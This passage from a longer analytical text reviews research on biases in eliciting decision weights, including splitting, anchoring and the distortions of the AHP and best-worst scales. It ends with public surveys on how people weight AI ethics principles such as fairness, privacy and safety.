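An analyst who knew *a* could reverse the calculation, but a single set of answers doesn't reveal *a*. Someone who reports 0.467, 0.317 and 0.217 might really hold those weights. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, therefore collected two sets of weights from each subject. The subjects, who worked for an electric utility, weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans to expand the power system, once in stages, following the tree, and once with all the attributes together. Jacobi and Hobbs then fitted a model in which people start from an even split at each division of the tree and adjust from there. The results supported a bias of this kind.

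A simplified calculation shows why two sets of weights help. Suppose one of two objectives has *n* of the K attributes, and its own weight is *b*. The formula predicts a weight of (1 − *a*)*b* + *a*/2 when people compare the two objectives directly, and a total of (1 − *a*)*b* + *an*/K when they weight all the attributes. The difference between the two is

$$a\left(\frac{n}{K} - \frac12\right)$$

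In Pöyhönen's example, *n* is 4 and K is 6, so the difference is *a*/6. For the subject who moved from 0.77 to 0.79, *a* is 0.12 and the subject's own weight for objective B is about 0.81. The group averages moved by 0.17, which gives an *a* of 1.02. Taken literally, that would mean the subjects' own preferences had no influence on the average answer. That seems too strong, so anchoring on an even split is probably not the only cause of the shift.

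### Other explanations

Pöyhönen thinks that people mainly use numbers to express a ranking. Suppose a respondent always counts down from 100 in tens. If they rank safety above helpfulness, they give safety 100 and helpfulness 90, so safety's weight is 0.53 however strongly they prefer it. Now suppose the respondent's own weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, and the analyst splits safety into two parts worth about 0.3 each. Helpfulness now ranks first and gets 100, the two parts get 90 and 80, and safety's total weight rises to 0.63. The anchoring formula with *a* = 0.5 predicts almost the same change, from 0.55 to 0.63.

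The two explanations predict different results if the respondent counts up from 10 instead. Before the split, safety gets 20 points and helpfulness 10, so safety's weight is 0.67. After the split, helpfulness gets 30 and the two parts of safety get 20 and 10, so safety's total drops to 0.50. Under the anchoring formula, splitting an objective raises its total for any *a* above zero, so anchoring can't produce this drop. The decreases that Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found in individuals therefore suggest that anchoring is at best part of the explanation, although careless answers might account for some of the decreases.

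Splitting an objective may also make its parts more salient, as Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt suggest. Someone who sees "privacy" on the list may realise they had left it out when they thought about safety, in which case the longer list might produce better weights. People also adjust their weights only weakly for ranges, which could contribute to the effect because each part of a split objective usually covers a smaller improvement than the whole did.

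Equal division is also a norm of fairness. People distributing aid may think that every recipient deserves the same amount, and survey respondents might treat objectives in a similar way, for instance if they see helpfulness as the users' interest and safety as everyone else's. Fairness to recipients alone wouldn't make allocations depend on how a list groups the recipients, but Williams and colleagues (2020) report that the grouping heavily influences people even when they allocate according to need. They cite a later experiment in which Xing and colleagues emphasized that the grouping was arbitrary and still found strong effects, even when participants saw both possible ways of dividing up incomes. Fairness also doesn't easily explain why people spread their own consumption evenly over time.

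Respondents may instead move towards equal weights out of caution, because they have only a vague sense of their own preferences. This is a bit like a statistician shrinking a noisy estimate towards a prior. If so, *a* measures uncertainty and should be smaller for people who know what they want. The result from Xing and colleagues is hard to explain this way too, because someone who can see both groupings has no obvious reason to start from the one on the answer sheet.

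People may also drift towards equal weights because they avoid extreme ones. Marttunen and colleagues cite Hobbs and Meier's observation that people seem reluctant to give main objectives extremely high or low weights. This reluctance would pull weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 closer together, much as anchoring does. But it should leave moderate weights such as 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 unchanged, whereas the anchoring formula with *a* = 0.5 would change them to 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27.

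Finally, people may enter the same number in every box because it is quick. If so, there should be many exact ties and fast answers, and fewer of both when people care about the result. Some respondents would give the default while others answered properly. If half of a sample reports a third for each objective and the other half honestly reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the averages are 0.467, 0.317 and 0.217. Everyone would report these same weights under anchoring with *a* = 0.5.

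### Weights in real planning decisions

Most of these experiments used students and made-up decisions. To check whether the same biases appear in practice, Marttunen and colleagues collected 230 sets of weights, some from individuals and some averaged over groups, from 61 environmental and energy projects. They looked for equalizing bias in 96 sets from projects with two to four main objectives. The lowest weight in a set averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. The lowest weight was more than 0.8 times the highest in only 5 percent of the sets.

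Marttunen and colleagues also checked 12 projects whose main objectives were economic, social and environmental, where people might be tempted to split the weights evenly three ways. The lowest weight was more than three quarters of the highest in only 5 of 55 sets of weights. They report no evidence of equalizing bias.

These results are good evidence that people in such projects don't usually answer 1/K. They don't rule out a weaker pull towards equal weights, because nobody knows how unequal the participants' own weights were. But the anchoring formula limits how strong that pull can be. Even an objective that a person doesn't care about gets a reported weight of *a*/K, so *a* can't be more than K times the lowest reported weight. If the lowest weight is 0.15, *a* is at most 0.45 with three objectives and 0.60 with four. A reported weight of zero would imply no anchoring. At least one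 objective got a zero in 13 of the 61 projects, although three projects accounted for about three quarters of the zeros.

Marttunen and colleagues' statistical test is less informative. They reasoned that equalizing bias would produce a high positive correlation between the lowest and highest weights, but found only a weak one, 0.196. But with two objectives, the highest weight is always one minus the lowest, so the correlation across sets of two weights would be −1 whether the weights were nearly equal or far apart.

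The same projects do show signs of partition dependence. Participants usually weighted the main objectives first and then divided each one's weight among its sub-objectives. If people start from an even split between the main objectives, a sub-objective with few siblings should end up with more weight. Marttunen and colleagues examined 103 sets of weights from trees with branches of unequal size. In 71 percent of them, the average sub-objective had more weight in the smallest branch than in the largest. In about a third, the two branches had roughly equal total weights. An even starting split would produce this pattern, but the smaller branches may also have contained more important items, since nobody assigned the trees at random.

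People can also give very uneven weights when a decision matters to them personally. Marttunen and colleagues cite research on decisions such as choosing a house, in which people give a few objectives high weights and pay less attention to the rest.

### Experience and instruction

Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce the effect. In their fifth study, Fox and colleagues found weaker partition dependence among people with more experience telling the options apart. In the sixth, the effect was smaller for participants whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. Marttunen and colleagues report that Huberman and Jiang found equal division less common among savers with more expertise. These results fit the idea that people split evenly when they have little else to go on.

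Experience doesn't remove the effect, though. The subjects in Jacobi and Hobbs's study were employees of an electric utility who weighted plans for a power system, presumably a subject they knew better than most students do, and the model still indicated a bias. Experienced and inexperienced people may also differ in other ways, such as how much effort they put into their answers, which complicates comparisons between them.

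Besides giving people experience, researchers have tried warning them about splitting bias. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Local residents and university students weighted the attributes using trees with different structures. Marttunen and colleagues include this study among those in which the bias persisted even though participants were instructed to avoid it. Some of the students treated the task as an exercise in calculating how to minimize the bias, so even consistent totals wouldn't have shown that they had thought harder about the lake. Pöyhönen reports that learning about the method can reduce the biases, but her groups were small and she calls the results preliminary.

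For AI objectives, this suggests that the general public might drift further towards equal weights than people who regularly choose between a more helpful answer and a safer one. That is an extrapolation from aid, savings and consumer choices.

### No correct weights to compare with

Suppose a respondent gives safety a weight of 0.5 as a single item, but a total of 0.65 when it is split into two parts. If the two parts together cover exactly what the single item did, at least one of the answers must be wrong, but the experiment can't show whether the first was too low or the second too high. Neither answer has to be more equal than the respondent's real preferences. It is therefore easier to show that weights depend on how the objectives are listed than to show that they are too equal.

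Probabilities are easier to check than weights, because researchers can compare forecasts with how often the events happen.

Another problem is that dividing money or consumer goods evenly can be sensible. Spreading savings across several funds can reduce risk, and choosing several kinds of candy provides variety. Equal weights on helpfulness and safety have neither benefit. Marttunen and colleagues note that the evidence for equalizing bias comes mainly from resource allocation and probability judgments, and they leave open whether the bias applies to weights on objectives.

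Researchers could choose the weights themselves, so that there are correct answers to compare with what people report. They might pay participants according to a hidden formula, let them learn it from many examples, and then ask them to state its weights. This would show whether people report weights they have learned as more equal than they are. The result might not apply to people's own values, especially if they have never had to decide how much of one they would trade for another until someone asks.

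## Experiments that change the elicitation format

Some experiments keep the list of objectives fixed and change the elicitation format, whereas splitting experiments change only the list. As with splitting, if someone's weights change, at least one set misstates their preferences, but the experiment doesn't show which one.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested for equalizing bias by changing the elicitation format. In their experiment, 146 university students weighted the attributes of a choice between means of public transport. The study covered point allocation, SMART, swing weighting, the AHP and the best-worst method, each with the attributes in a flat list and in a hierarchy. The AHP and the best-worst method showed less equalizing bias than the other three methods. The hierarchy reduced the bias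 in all five, by amounts that differed significantly between methods.

Rezaei and colleagues take this as support for remedies that earlier researchers had proposed. Their reading assumes that the students' real weights, which nobody knows, were less equal than the ones they gave, and that a format that spreads weights out moves the stated weights closer to the real ones. The AHP and the best-worst method use a scale that tends to push weights apart, and a hierarchy can do so through arithmetic alone. Rezaei invented the best-worst method, so an independent replication would be useful.

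The result for point allocation may not carry over to direct rating. Doyle, Green and Bottomley argued in 1997 that the two formats are not equivalent.

### The same trip under three formats

The same three researchers give detailed figures in a companion study of a similar transport choice. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, also had 146 participants, who were students in Tehran familiar with multi-criteria methods. The participants considered a fixed trip across the city by rapid transit bus, ordinary bus, taxi or metro. They weighted cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort with SMART, swing weighting and the best-worst method, in random order. These are the average weights for the 84 people who named the same most and least important attributes under all three formats:

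| Attribute's place in the person's ranking | Swing | SMART | Best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Third | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.248 | 0.360 | 0.494 |

The gap between the highest and lowest weights is twice as large under the best-worst method as under swing weighting. Based on the average weights, offsetting a loss on the most important attribute takes a gain on the least important one that is about three times as large under swing weighting and about nine times as large under the best-worst method.

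The difference between SMART and the best-worst method at the bottom of the ranking is small and not statistically significant. The best-worst method produces a wider spread because it gives more weight to the top attribute and less to the two middle ones.

The table leaves out 62 of the 146 participants because their most or least important attribute changed with the format. For the three attributes that made up "time", the same rule excluded 94 people. Someone who finds two attributes about equally important has more reason to change which one they rank higher than someone with a clear favourite. The exclusions therefore probably removed many of the people for whom nearly equal weights were right, so the remaining sample is poorly suited to estimating how often equal weights are a mistake.

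### Counting up from 10 and down from 100

The starting numbers, 10 for the least important attribute in SMART and 100 for the most important one in swing weighting, seem to affect all the scores that follow. In the anchoring study, about 55 percent of participants gave scores below 50 under SMART, compared with about 17 percent under swing weighting.

Pöyhönen illustrates the effect with a person who scores four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 under SMART, then 70, 80, 90 and 100 under swing weighting. The order is the same. The normalised weights are 0.07, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.50 under SMART, and 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29 under swing weighting. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest drops from 7 to 1.4.

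People also favour round numbers. In the job experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found that 44 percent of participants used only multiples of ten under SMART, and 62 percent did under swing weighting. With direct rating, 35 percent used only multiples of ten and another 33 percent used only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Few went outside the range from 10 to 100. Under SMART, 4 percent gave a score above 100, and under swing weighting, 2 percent gave one below 10.

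People's use of round numbers can also explain why weights spread out as a list gets longer. Someone might score two attributes 100 and 80, then give a third attribute 50. The ratio of largest to smallest weight rises from 1.25 to 2, even though the person still compares the first two in the same way.

Rezaei and colleagues offer a different explanation, that respondents adjust too little from the starting number. The imagined respondent's real weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for truthfulness and 0.2 for helpfulness, so the correct SMART scores are 25, 15 and 10. If the respondent moves only halfway from 10 to each correct score, the answers are 17.5, 12.5 and 10, which give weights of 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25. The correct swing scores are 100, 60 and 40. Moving halfway from 100 gives 100, 80 and 70, or weights of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28.

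Both sets are too equal, and the swing weights are the more equal of the two. This holds in general. If R is the true ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and *a* is the share of the answer that stays at the starting number, the reported ratios are

$$\text{SMART: } (1-a)R + a \qquad\qquad \text{Swing: } \frac{1}{(1-a)/R + a}$$

These are the weighted arithmetic and harmonic means of R and 1. Both lie between 1 and R, and the harmonic mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean.

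The paper's proof that swing weights are flatter assumes instead that people understate SMART scores most for the least important attributes. That would make SMART weights steeper than the true ones, which conflicts with the paper's claim that both formats flatten them. Anchoring on 10 doesn't require this assumption, because people give the least important attribute exactly 10 and score the others too close to it.

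Pöyhönen thinks that respondents use numbers mainly to rank, which would also make swing weights flatter than SMART weights. If people instead adjust too little, their numbers still reflect the strength of their preferences, and an analyst who knew *a* could recover the real weights. But no correction can recover exchange rates from numbers that give only a ranking, because the respondent never reported those rates.

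### The 1–9 scale

The AHP can push weights too far apart. If a respondent rates one of two objectives as 3 times as important as the other, the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25. Many people who choose a 3 probably don't have that ratio in mind, because the scale also labels its numbers with words. Rezaei gives the label for 3 as "moderate importance", and the job experiment used "slightly more important".

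The balanced version of the scale assigns different ratios to the same verbal labels. In this version, "slightly more important" stands for a ratio of 1.5, which gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40. "Strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 2.33 instead of the usual 5, which lowers the larger weight from 0.83 to 0.70.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave some participants the usual scale and others the balanced one. The ratio between the two most important attributes averaged 3.8 to 3.9 on the usual scale and 2.2 to 2.4 on the balanced one. When the same people rated the attributes directly, it averaged 1.3 to 1.6. The table compares formats by the average ratio of each person's largest weight to their smallest.

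| Format | Three attributes | Five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 2.75 | 3.54 |
| Trade-off questions | 2.82 | 4.78 |
| Direct rating | 3.08 | 3.93 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 3.51–3.60 | 5.61–6.46 |
| SMART | 5.45 | 6.19 |
| AHP, 1–9 scale | 6.04–6.19 | 7.08–7.38 |

The AHP has two figures in each cell because only some of its participants saw the attributes' ranges in the questions, whereas everyone saw them in the other formats. Showing the ranges made no clear difference. Among the formats that both experiments cover, the AHP's usual scale produces the most unequal weights, followed by SMART and then swing weighting, the same order as in the transport studies. But changing only the numbers assigned to the AHP's verbal answers removes much of its extra spread.

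Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's figures suggest that people paid some attention to the number each phrase stood for. The researchers conclude that people paid none, because they chose each phrase about equally often whatever its number. On the usual scale, 86 percent of the judgements expressed a ratio of 3 or more. Only the top four steps of the balanced scale are worth that much, so if people had thought in ratios, about 86 percent of their judgements should have fallen on those steps. If they had ignored the numbers, the share should have been 30 percent, as it was for the same four steps on the usual scale. The actual share was 45 percent, so it looks as though people adjusted about a quarter of the way from 30 to 86 percent, though chance may account for part of the difference because different people used the two scales.

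The elicitation format can change which response wins in the painkiller example, where B beats A once safety's weight exceeds 0.57. Suppose a rater considers safety slightly more important than helpfulness. Choosing that phrase gives safety a weight of 0.75 on the usual AHP scale and 0.60 on the balanced scale, so B wins on both, though narrowly on the second. If the rater expresses the same opinion in swing weighting as 100 points for safety and 80 for helpfulness, safety gets 0.56 and A wins.

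### Naming a best and a worst

The best-worst method requires people to start by choosing a most and a least important objective, so someone who values all the objectives equally has to choose arbitrarily. They can still get equal weights by answering 1, for "equal", in every comparison, but the opening question implies that the objectives should differ in importance. If they rate the best objective just one step above the worst, the ratio between the two weights is already 2 to 1. With three objectives, the weights could then be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, depending on how the third compares with the other two.

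Rezaei and colleagues think the best-worst method gives less equal weights for a different reason. Its two sets of comparisons, one with the best attribute and one with the worst, would produce opposite errors that cancel out. This resembles a known remedy for anchoring, in which people consider why their first answer might be wrong. When they calculated weights from each set separately, comparisons with the best attribute gave higher weights to the top and bottom attributes and lower weights to the middle ones. Comparisons with the worst attribute had the opposite effect. The combined weights fell between the two.

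A compromise helps if the errors lie on opposite sides of the truth, but both sets of comparisons use the 1–9 scale and could exaggerate together. Suppose the imagined respondent, with real weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, chooses by the words. Safety is "slightly" more important than truthfulness (3) and "strongly" more important than helpfulness (5), while truthfulness is "slightly" more important than helpfulness (3). The possible weights are:

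| Comparisons used | Safety | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the best objective only | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| With the worst objective only | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Both (linear best-worst method) | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Real weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The two sets of weights differ as Rezaei and colleagues describe, but both give safety too much weight and helpfulness too little, so combining them can't remove the error. Swing weighting would come closer to the real weights, at 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, if this respondent adjusted only halfway from 100. With more careful answers of 2, 3 and 2, the linear best-worst method comes much closer, at 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The method could therefore correct equalizing bias in people who think in ratios but overcorrect it in people who go by the scale's verbal labels.

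### Lists and hierarchies

The finding that a hierarchy reduces equalizing bias under all five formats also needs careful interpretation, because a hierarchy can make weights less equal even when the respondent expresses no preference. Suppose a hierarchy has two branches, one with a single item and one with three. A respondent who answers "equal" at every level gives each branch 0.5, so the single item gets 0.5 and the other three get about 0.167 each. In a flat list, the same respondent would give all four items 0.25.

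The transport hierarchy in the anchoring study has one item each under cost and environmental friendliness, and three each under time and comfort. Equal answers at each level give a weight of 0.25 to the two single items and 0.083 to each of the other six. A flat list would give all eight items 0.125. If researchers measure equalizing bias by the spread of the eight final weights, a participant with no preferences will seem less biased with the hierarchy than with the flat list. Measuring the spread within each branch would avoid this, although shorter lists tend to have smaller spreads anyway.

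Multiplying weights down the tree also extends the range of possible answers. The AHP's scale stops at a ratio of 9, but two levels of "extremely more important" produce a ratio of 81 between the final weights. Similarly, people who keep their scores between 10 and 100, as nearly everyone did in the job experiment, can't exceed a ratio of 10 in a flat list but can reach 100 in a two-level tree. A flat list may therefore be too compressed for people with strong preferences, and a hierarchy could serve them better. However, the same spread can come from strong preferences or from the shape of the tree.

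Huang and Brunelli (2026), in *Pivot-Linked Elicitation*, object to hierarchical weighting because broad objectives such as "economic" and "environmental" performance are too abstract to compare easily, and ranking them can feel like taking a political position. They also object that a small change at the top of the hierarchy has a large effect. On the AHP's scale, moving a single judgement from 1 to 2 doubles the weight of every item in one branch relative to every item in the other. With two branches, the branch weights shift from 0.50 each to 0.67 and 0.33.

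Respondents also never compare items from different branches directly. This can hide preferences that are perfectly coherent. A developer might want the following weights:

| Branch | Items and weights | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Accuracy 0.30, brevity 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Safety | Physical safety 0.25, privacy 0.20, legal compliance 0.15 | 0.60 |

The most important item falls under helpfulness, but the safety items have a larger total. Someone thinking mainly about accuracy and physical safety could easily answer that helpfulness matters more, and the calculation would then reduce the weight of all three safety items.

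Huang and Brunelli propose keeping the groups but not asking how important each group is. Respondents first compare the items within each group, then compare a few key items across groups, typically the most and least important of each. A single model fits weights to all the answers. Here, the developer would compare accuracy with physical safety, and brevity with legal compliance. This could reduce the dependence on vague headings, but someone still has to draw up the list of items.

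### Less equal and more accurate

Researchers need tasks with known answers to tell whether a format elicits accurate weights, because the spread of a person's weights alone can't show this. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes one such experiment, an estimation task that Rezaei published in 2021. With both SMART and swing weighting, people gave the less important items more than their actual weight and the more important items less. This is the best evidence that the two formats flatten weights. Results from the two formats differed by only about 0.02 for both the largest and the smallest item. The task used graphical displays, and Rezaei and colleagues warn that the type of display can affect how precisely people estimate.

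Two other experiments with known answers suggest, by contrast, that more equal weights can be more accurate. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that Schoner and Wedley tested the AHP in 1989 on objects whose real weights they knew, and that it was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART. The AHP tends to give more unequal weights than that procedure. In 1997, Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo found that replacing the AHP's usual scale with the balanced scale reduced the spread of the weights and made them more accurate.

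SMART and swing weighting can produce weights that are too equal, and the AHP's usual scale can produce weights that are too unequal. Switching from swing weighting to the AHP might therefore bring someone closer to their real weights or overshoot them. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the same could be true of the best-worst method and call for more research.

In all of these tests, people estimate something that has a correct answer, which may be easier than deciding how much two values matter. The tests can expose distortions caused by a scale or a starting number, but they can't show how far people's weights on helpfulness and safety are from the ones they would endorse after thinking it through.

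Trade-off questions can also produce weights that are too unequal. In the job experiment, 35 of 373 participants gave answers that implied a weight of zero for one of their attributes. For example, a participant might say that a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects is as good as one with the lowest salary and the same prospects, which would mean that salary didn't matter. The participants had picked the attributes themselves, so they probably weren't indifferent to them and more likely misunderstood a hard question. These answers would score very highly on a measure on which any departure from equality counts as an improvement.

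The choice of reference objective, the one with which respondents compare all the others, can also distort the trade-off procedure. Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 participants who considered three attributes of an apartment. They predicted that using the most important attribute as the reference would raise the weights of the top and bottom attributes at the expense of the middle one, and that using the least important attribute would do the reverse. They found a significant anchoring effect, and using both references reduced it. A single measure of spread could miss this distortion because it doesn't simply make weights more or less equal.

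More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Rezaei reports that the best-worst method produced more consistent answers than the AHP in his 2015 experiment. In the job experiment, the balanced scale produced more consistent answers than the usual one. On an index where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is the worst possible, people given five attributes averaged 0.34 to 0.39 on the usual scale and 0.22 to 0.33 on the balanced one. The balanced scale also produced more equal weights.

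At the end of the job experiment, participants rated how well the overall scores from each format matched their views, from 1 (best) to 5. The average rating was 2.43 for direct rating, 2.54 for swing weighting, 2.76 for trade-off questions, and between 2.41 and 2.75 for the four versions of the AHP. Participants seem to have been about equally satisfied with weights that were close together and weights that were far apart, so their opinions don't settle which format is better.

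One reason may be that the format often didn't change the decision. All the formats produced the same full ranking of the jobs for 56 percent of participants and the same top job for 69 percent. For the other 31 percent, the top job depended on the format, even though they were comparing only three jobs. Developers who use weights to score large numbers of AI responses would probably find more disagreements between formats, especially in conflicts where the two totals are close.

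### An experiment on AI objectives

The format experiments on people's own preferences cover transport, jobs and apartments, and none are known for AI objectives. People would probably also answer in multiples of ten and rely on the wording when they weight helpfulness and safety, since those habits don't seem specific to any subject. The size of the effects is much harder to guess.

A useful experiment would first show participants example responses that define the top and bottom of each scale. It would then randomly assign each person to one format. Having everyone use several formats requires fewer participants, but people may carry numbers over from one format to the next, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect happened with direct rating. The formats should include both AHP scales, so researchers can separate the effect of comparing objectives in pairs from the effect of the numbers on the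 scale. Every format should allow ties, and researchers should tell participants using the best-worst method that their "best" and "worst" may be equally important.

Part of the experiment could use known weights, taken from a hidden formula that participants learn beforehand and then describe in their assigned format. Some participants would learn equal weights, others 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and others 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For each format, the researchers would estimate *b* in

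$$\text{reported weight} = \frac1K + b\left(\text{true weight} - \frac1K\right)$$

A value of 1 would mean that the format preserves differences between weights on average. A value below 1 would indicate equalizing bias, and a value above 1 would indicate exaggeration. The group with equal true weights is needed to show whether a format creates differences where none exist.

In the other part, participants would report their own weights and later choose between pairs of AI responses that put the objectives in conflict. For each pair, the researchers would calculate the safety weight at which the higher-scoring response changes, and they would pick pairs that spread these weights widely. They could then compare how often the weights from each format predict participants' choices. Repeating some pairs would show how often people contradict themselves, which limits how accurately any weights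 could predict their choices.

The researchers should also vary the layout independently of the format. Some participants would see a flat list, others a tree with branches of equal size, and others a tree with branches of unequal size. If the weights are less equal than in the flat list only when the branches are unequal, the layout is probably responsible. If they are also less equal when the branches are equal, the hierarchy may be making it easier for people to express strong preferences.

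In the anchoring study, the gap between a person's highest and lowest weights had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the gap varies as much for AI objectives, about 63 people per format would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two formats at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing many pairs of formats would take more people. The main analysis should keep participants whose later choices don't favour their most important objective, because excluding them would remove the people most likely to hold nearly equal weights.

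## Surveys of the public on AI principles

Several surveys have asked the public to judge AI systems that satisfy some ethical principles and violate others. In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked German internet users about software that looks for tax fraud. They concluded that respondents largely considered seven principles equally important.

### Eight versions of a tax-fraud detector

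Respondents first read what each principle would mean for the software. For example, fairness meant that no group is systematically disadvantaged, and accountability meant that the tax authority takes full responsibility for false accusations. The other principles were explainability, security, accuracy, privacy and "machine autonomy", which meant no human supervision. The researchers included machine autonomy because they thought some people might trust a machine more than a biased or corrupt official.

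Respondents then saw eight cards, each describing a version of the software with a tick or a cross for every principle, and rated each version from 1 to 7. One card had seven ticks and the others had three each. Every principle had a tick on four cards, so a person's coefficient for a principle is their average rating of those four cards minus their average rating of the other four. This is a form of conjoint analysis, although people rated the options instead of choosing between them. Respondents didn't divide up points, so anchoring on an even split can't explain the results.

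These are the average coefficients for 1,099 people, and each one's share of their total, 4.31:

| Principle | Coefficient | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Fairness | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Privacy | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Security | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Explainability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Machine autonomy | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Equal weighting would give each of the seven principles a weight of 0.14. Six are fairly close to that, and the relative entropy is 0.99. But machine autonomy has only half that weight, and accountability counts 2.5 times as much as machine autonomy. "About equally important" is a reasonable summary of the average weights for those six principles, provided that the method measured them correctly.

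The card with all seven ticks is a reason for doubt, because it raises all seven coefficients by the same amount. Its average rating was about 5.3, while the other cards averaged between 2.6 and 3.1. If the three-tick cards had all received the same average rating, every coefficient would be 0.61 and every share exactly 1/7.

This wouldn't matter if each tick added a fixed amount to a person's approval. But some people may give extra credit to a system with no crosses. Suppose this bonus is 1.2 points, about half the gap between the complete card and the rest. It would then add 0.30 to every coefficient. Subtracting that 0.30 leaves accountability with a share of 0.23, privacy with 0.16 and machine autonomy with 0.01, a much less equal split. The size of the bonus can't be estimated from the survey, because no card had four, five or six ticks. One person's answers also can't reveal a poor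 fit, since seven coefficients and a constant always reproduce eight ratings exactly.

The ranges are also vague. A cross for accuracy might mean occasional mistakes to one respondent and constant mistakes to another, and the weight each gives to accuracy depends on which they imagine.

### The groups behind the average

Kieslich and colleagues also looked for groups of people with similar coefficients, using a method called k-means clustering. The data suggested either five or eleven groups, and they chose five because these were easier to interpret. Working back from each group's average ratings gives the following coefficients:

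| Group | Share of sample | Explainability | Fairness | Security | Accountability | Accuracy | Privacy | Machine autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Concerned | 31% | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Indifferent | 24% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Safety Concerned | 15% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.27 | 1.62 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 0.15 |
| Fairness Concerned | 15% | 0.53 | 1.67 | 0.48 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
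| Human in the Loop | 14% | −0.17 | −0.12 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.43 | 0.11 | −1.03 |

Machine autonomy has a low average weight, but people disagree sharply about it. Its coefficient is 1.05 in the largest group and −1.03 in the group that wants a human in the loop. The second group liked the card with seven ticks least, because it included an unsupervised machine.

Fairness and privacy have the same average coefficient, 0.66, but few people in the two middle groups seem to weight them equally. Between these two principles alone, the Fairness Concerned give fairness 0.79 and privacy 0.21, while the Safety Concerned give fairness 0.20 and privacy 0.80. The two groups are almost the same size (166 and 167 people), so their differences nearly cancel out in the average.

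The earlier example, in which half of the people weight helpfulness and safety at (0.8, 0.2) and the other half at (0.2, 0.8), shows what can go wrong when a developer uses such an average. Suppose these people are the users and the developer has three possible responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total for first half | Total for second half | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
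| Very helpful | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Very safe | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Equal weights select the compromise, although no user ranks it first. That could be the right choice if everyone has to get the same response, because either of the other responses would leave half the users with 0.34. If the system can adapt to its users, the compromise gives each of them 0.16 less than the response they rank first.

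About a third of the German sample, the Ethically Concerned, seems to weight the principles equally. Kieslich and colleagues say this group considers all the principles equally important. The group gave the card with every principle ticked an average of 6.34 and every other card about 2. Under the additive model, they would rate a system with no ticks at −1.1, but the scale starts at 1, so the model can't describe this group over the whole range.

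Many respondents with equal weights may simply have demanded a system without faults. Someone who gives a 7 to the card that satisfies every principle and a 2 to every other card gets a coefficient of 1.25 for each principle. The weights are equal only because this person rejected every imperfect system. A developer who has to give up some privacy for accuracy learns very little from such ratings.

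The group sizes are also only rough. K-means clustering sorts people partly by how strongly their ratings vary, so two people with the same relative weights can end up in different groups. The researchers left out 104 people who rated all eight cards the same. Including them wouldn't change the average shares, since all their coefficients are zero. But if they had joined the Indifferent, that group would have made up 31 percent of the sample instead of 24 percent.

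### Importance ratings and forced priorities

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked the same people about AI values in three ways. After removing inattentive participants, they had 516 people from a sample representative of the US population, 607 crowdworkers and 140 people who work on AI.

The first task was to pick the five most important values from a list of twelve. If people had picked at random, about 42 percent would have picked each value. In the representative sample, 76 percent picked safety, and more than 60 percent picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. People evidently didn't treat all twelve values alike when they had to leave seven out.

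The second task placed the values in a specific setting, such as a bank that screens loan applicants or a clinic that predicts disease. Participants rated the importance of one value at a time on a five-point scale, and most of the ratings were high. The baseline in a regression of these ratings is a white man from the representative sample judging the bank's system. His predicted ratings, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, are between 0.77 and 0.83 for six of the values and 0.62 for autonomy. Dividing each rating by the total, as an analyst would with direct ratings, gives autonomy a weight of 0.11 and the others 0.14 or 0.15, so the largest weight is only 1.3 times the smallest.

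In the third task, participants had to set priorities between two values. In one question, participants read that treating everyone equally might make the system's predictions less accurate, and were asked whether the developers should prioritize fairness or performance. They could express a strong or a weak preference, or say they were undecided.

All three samples put safety above autonomy and transparency. Most people also put privacy above performance and fairness. The representative sample split almost evenly only on fairness versus performance.

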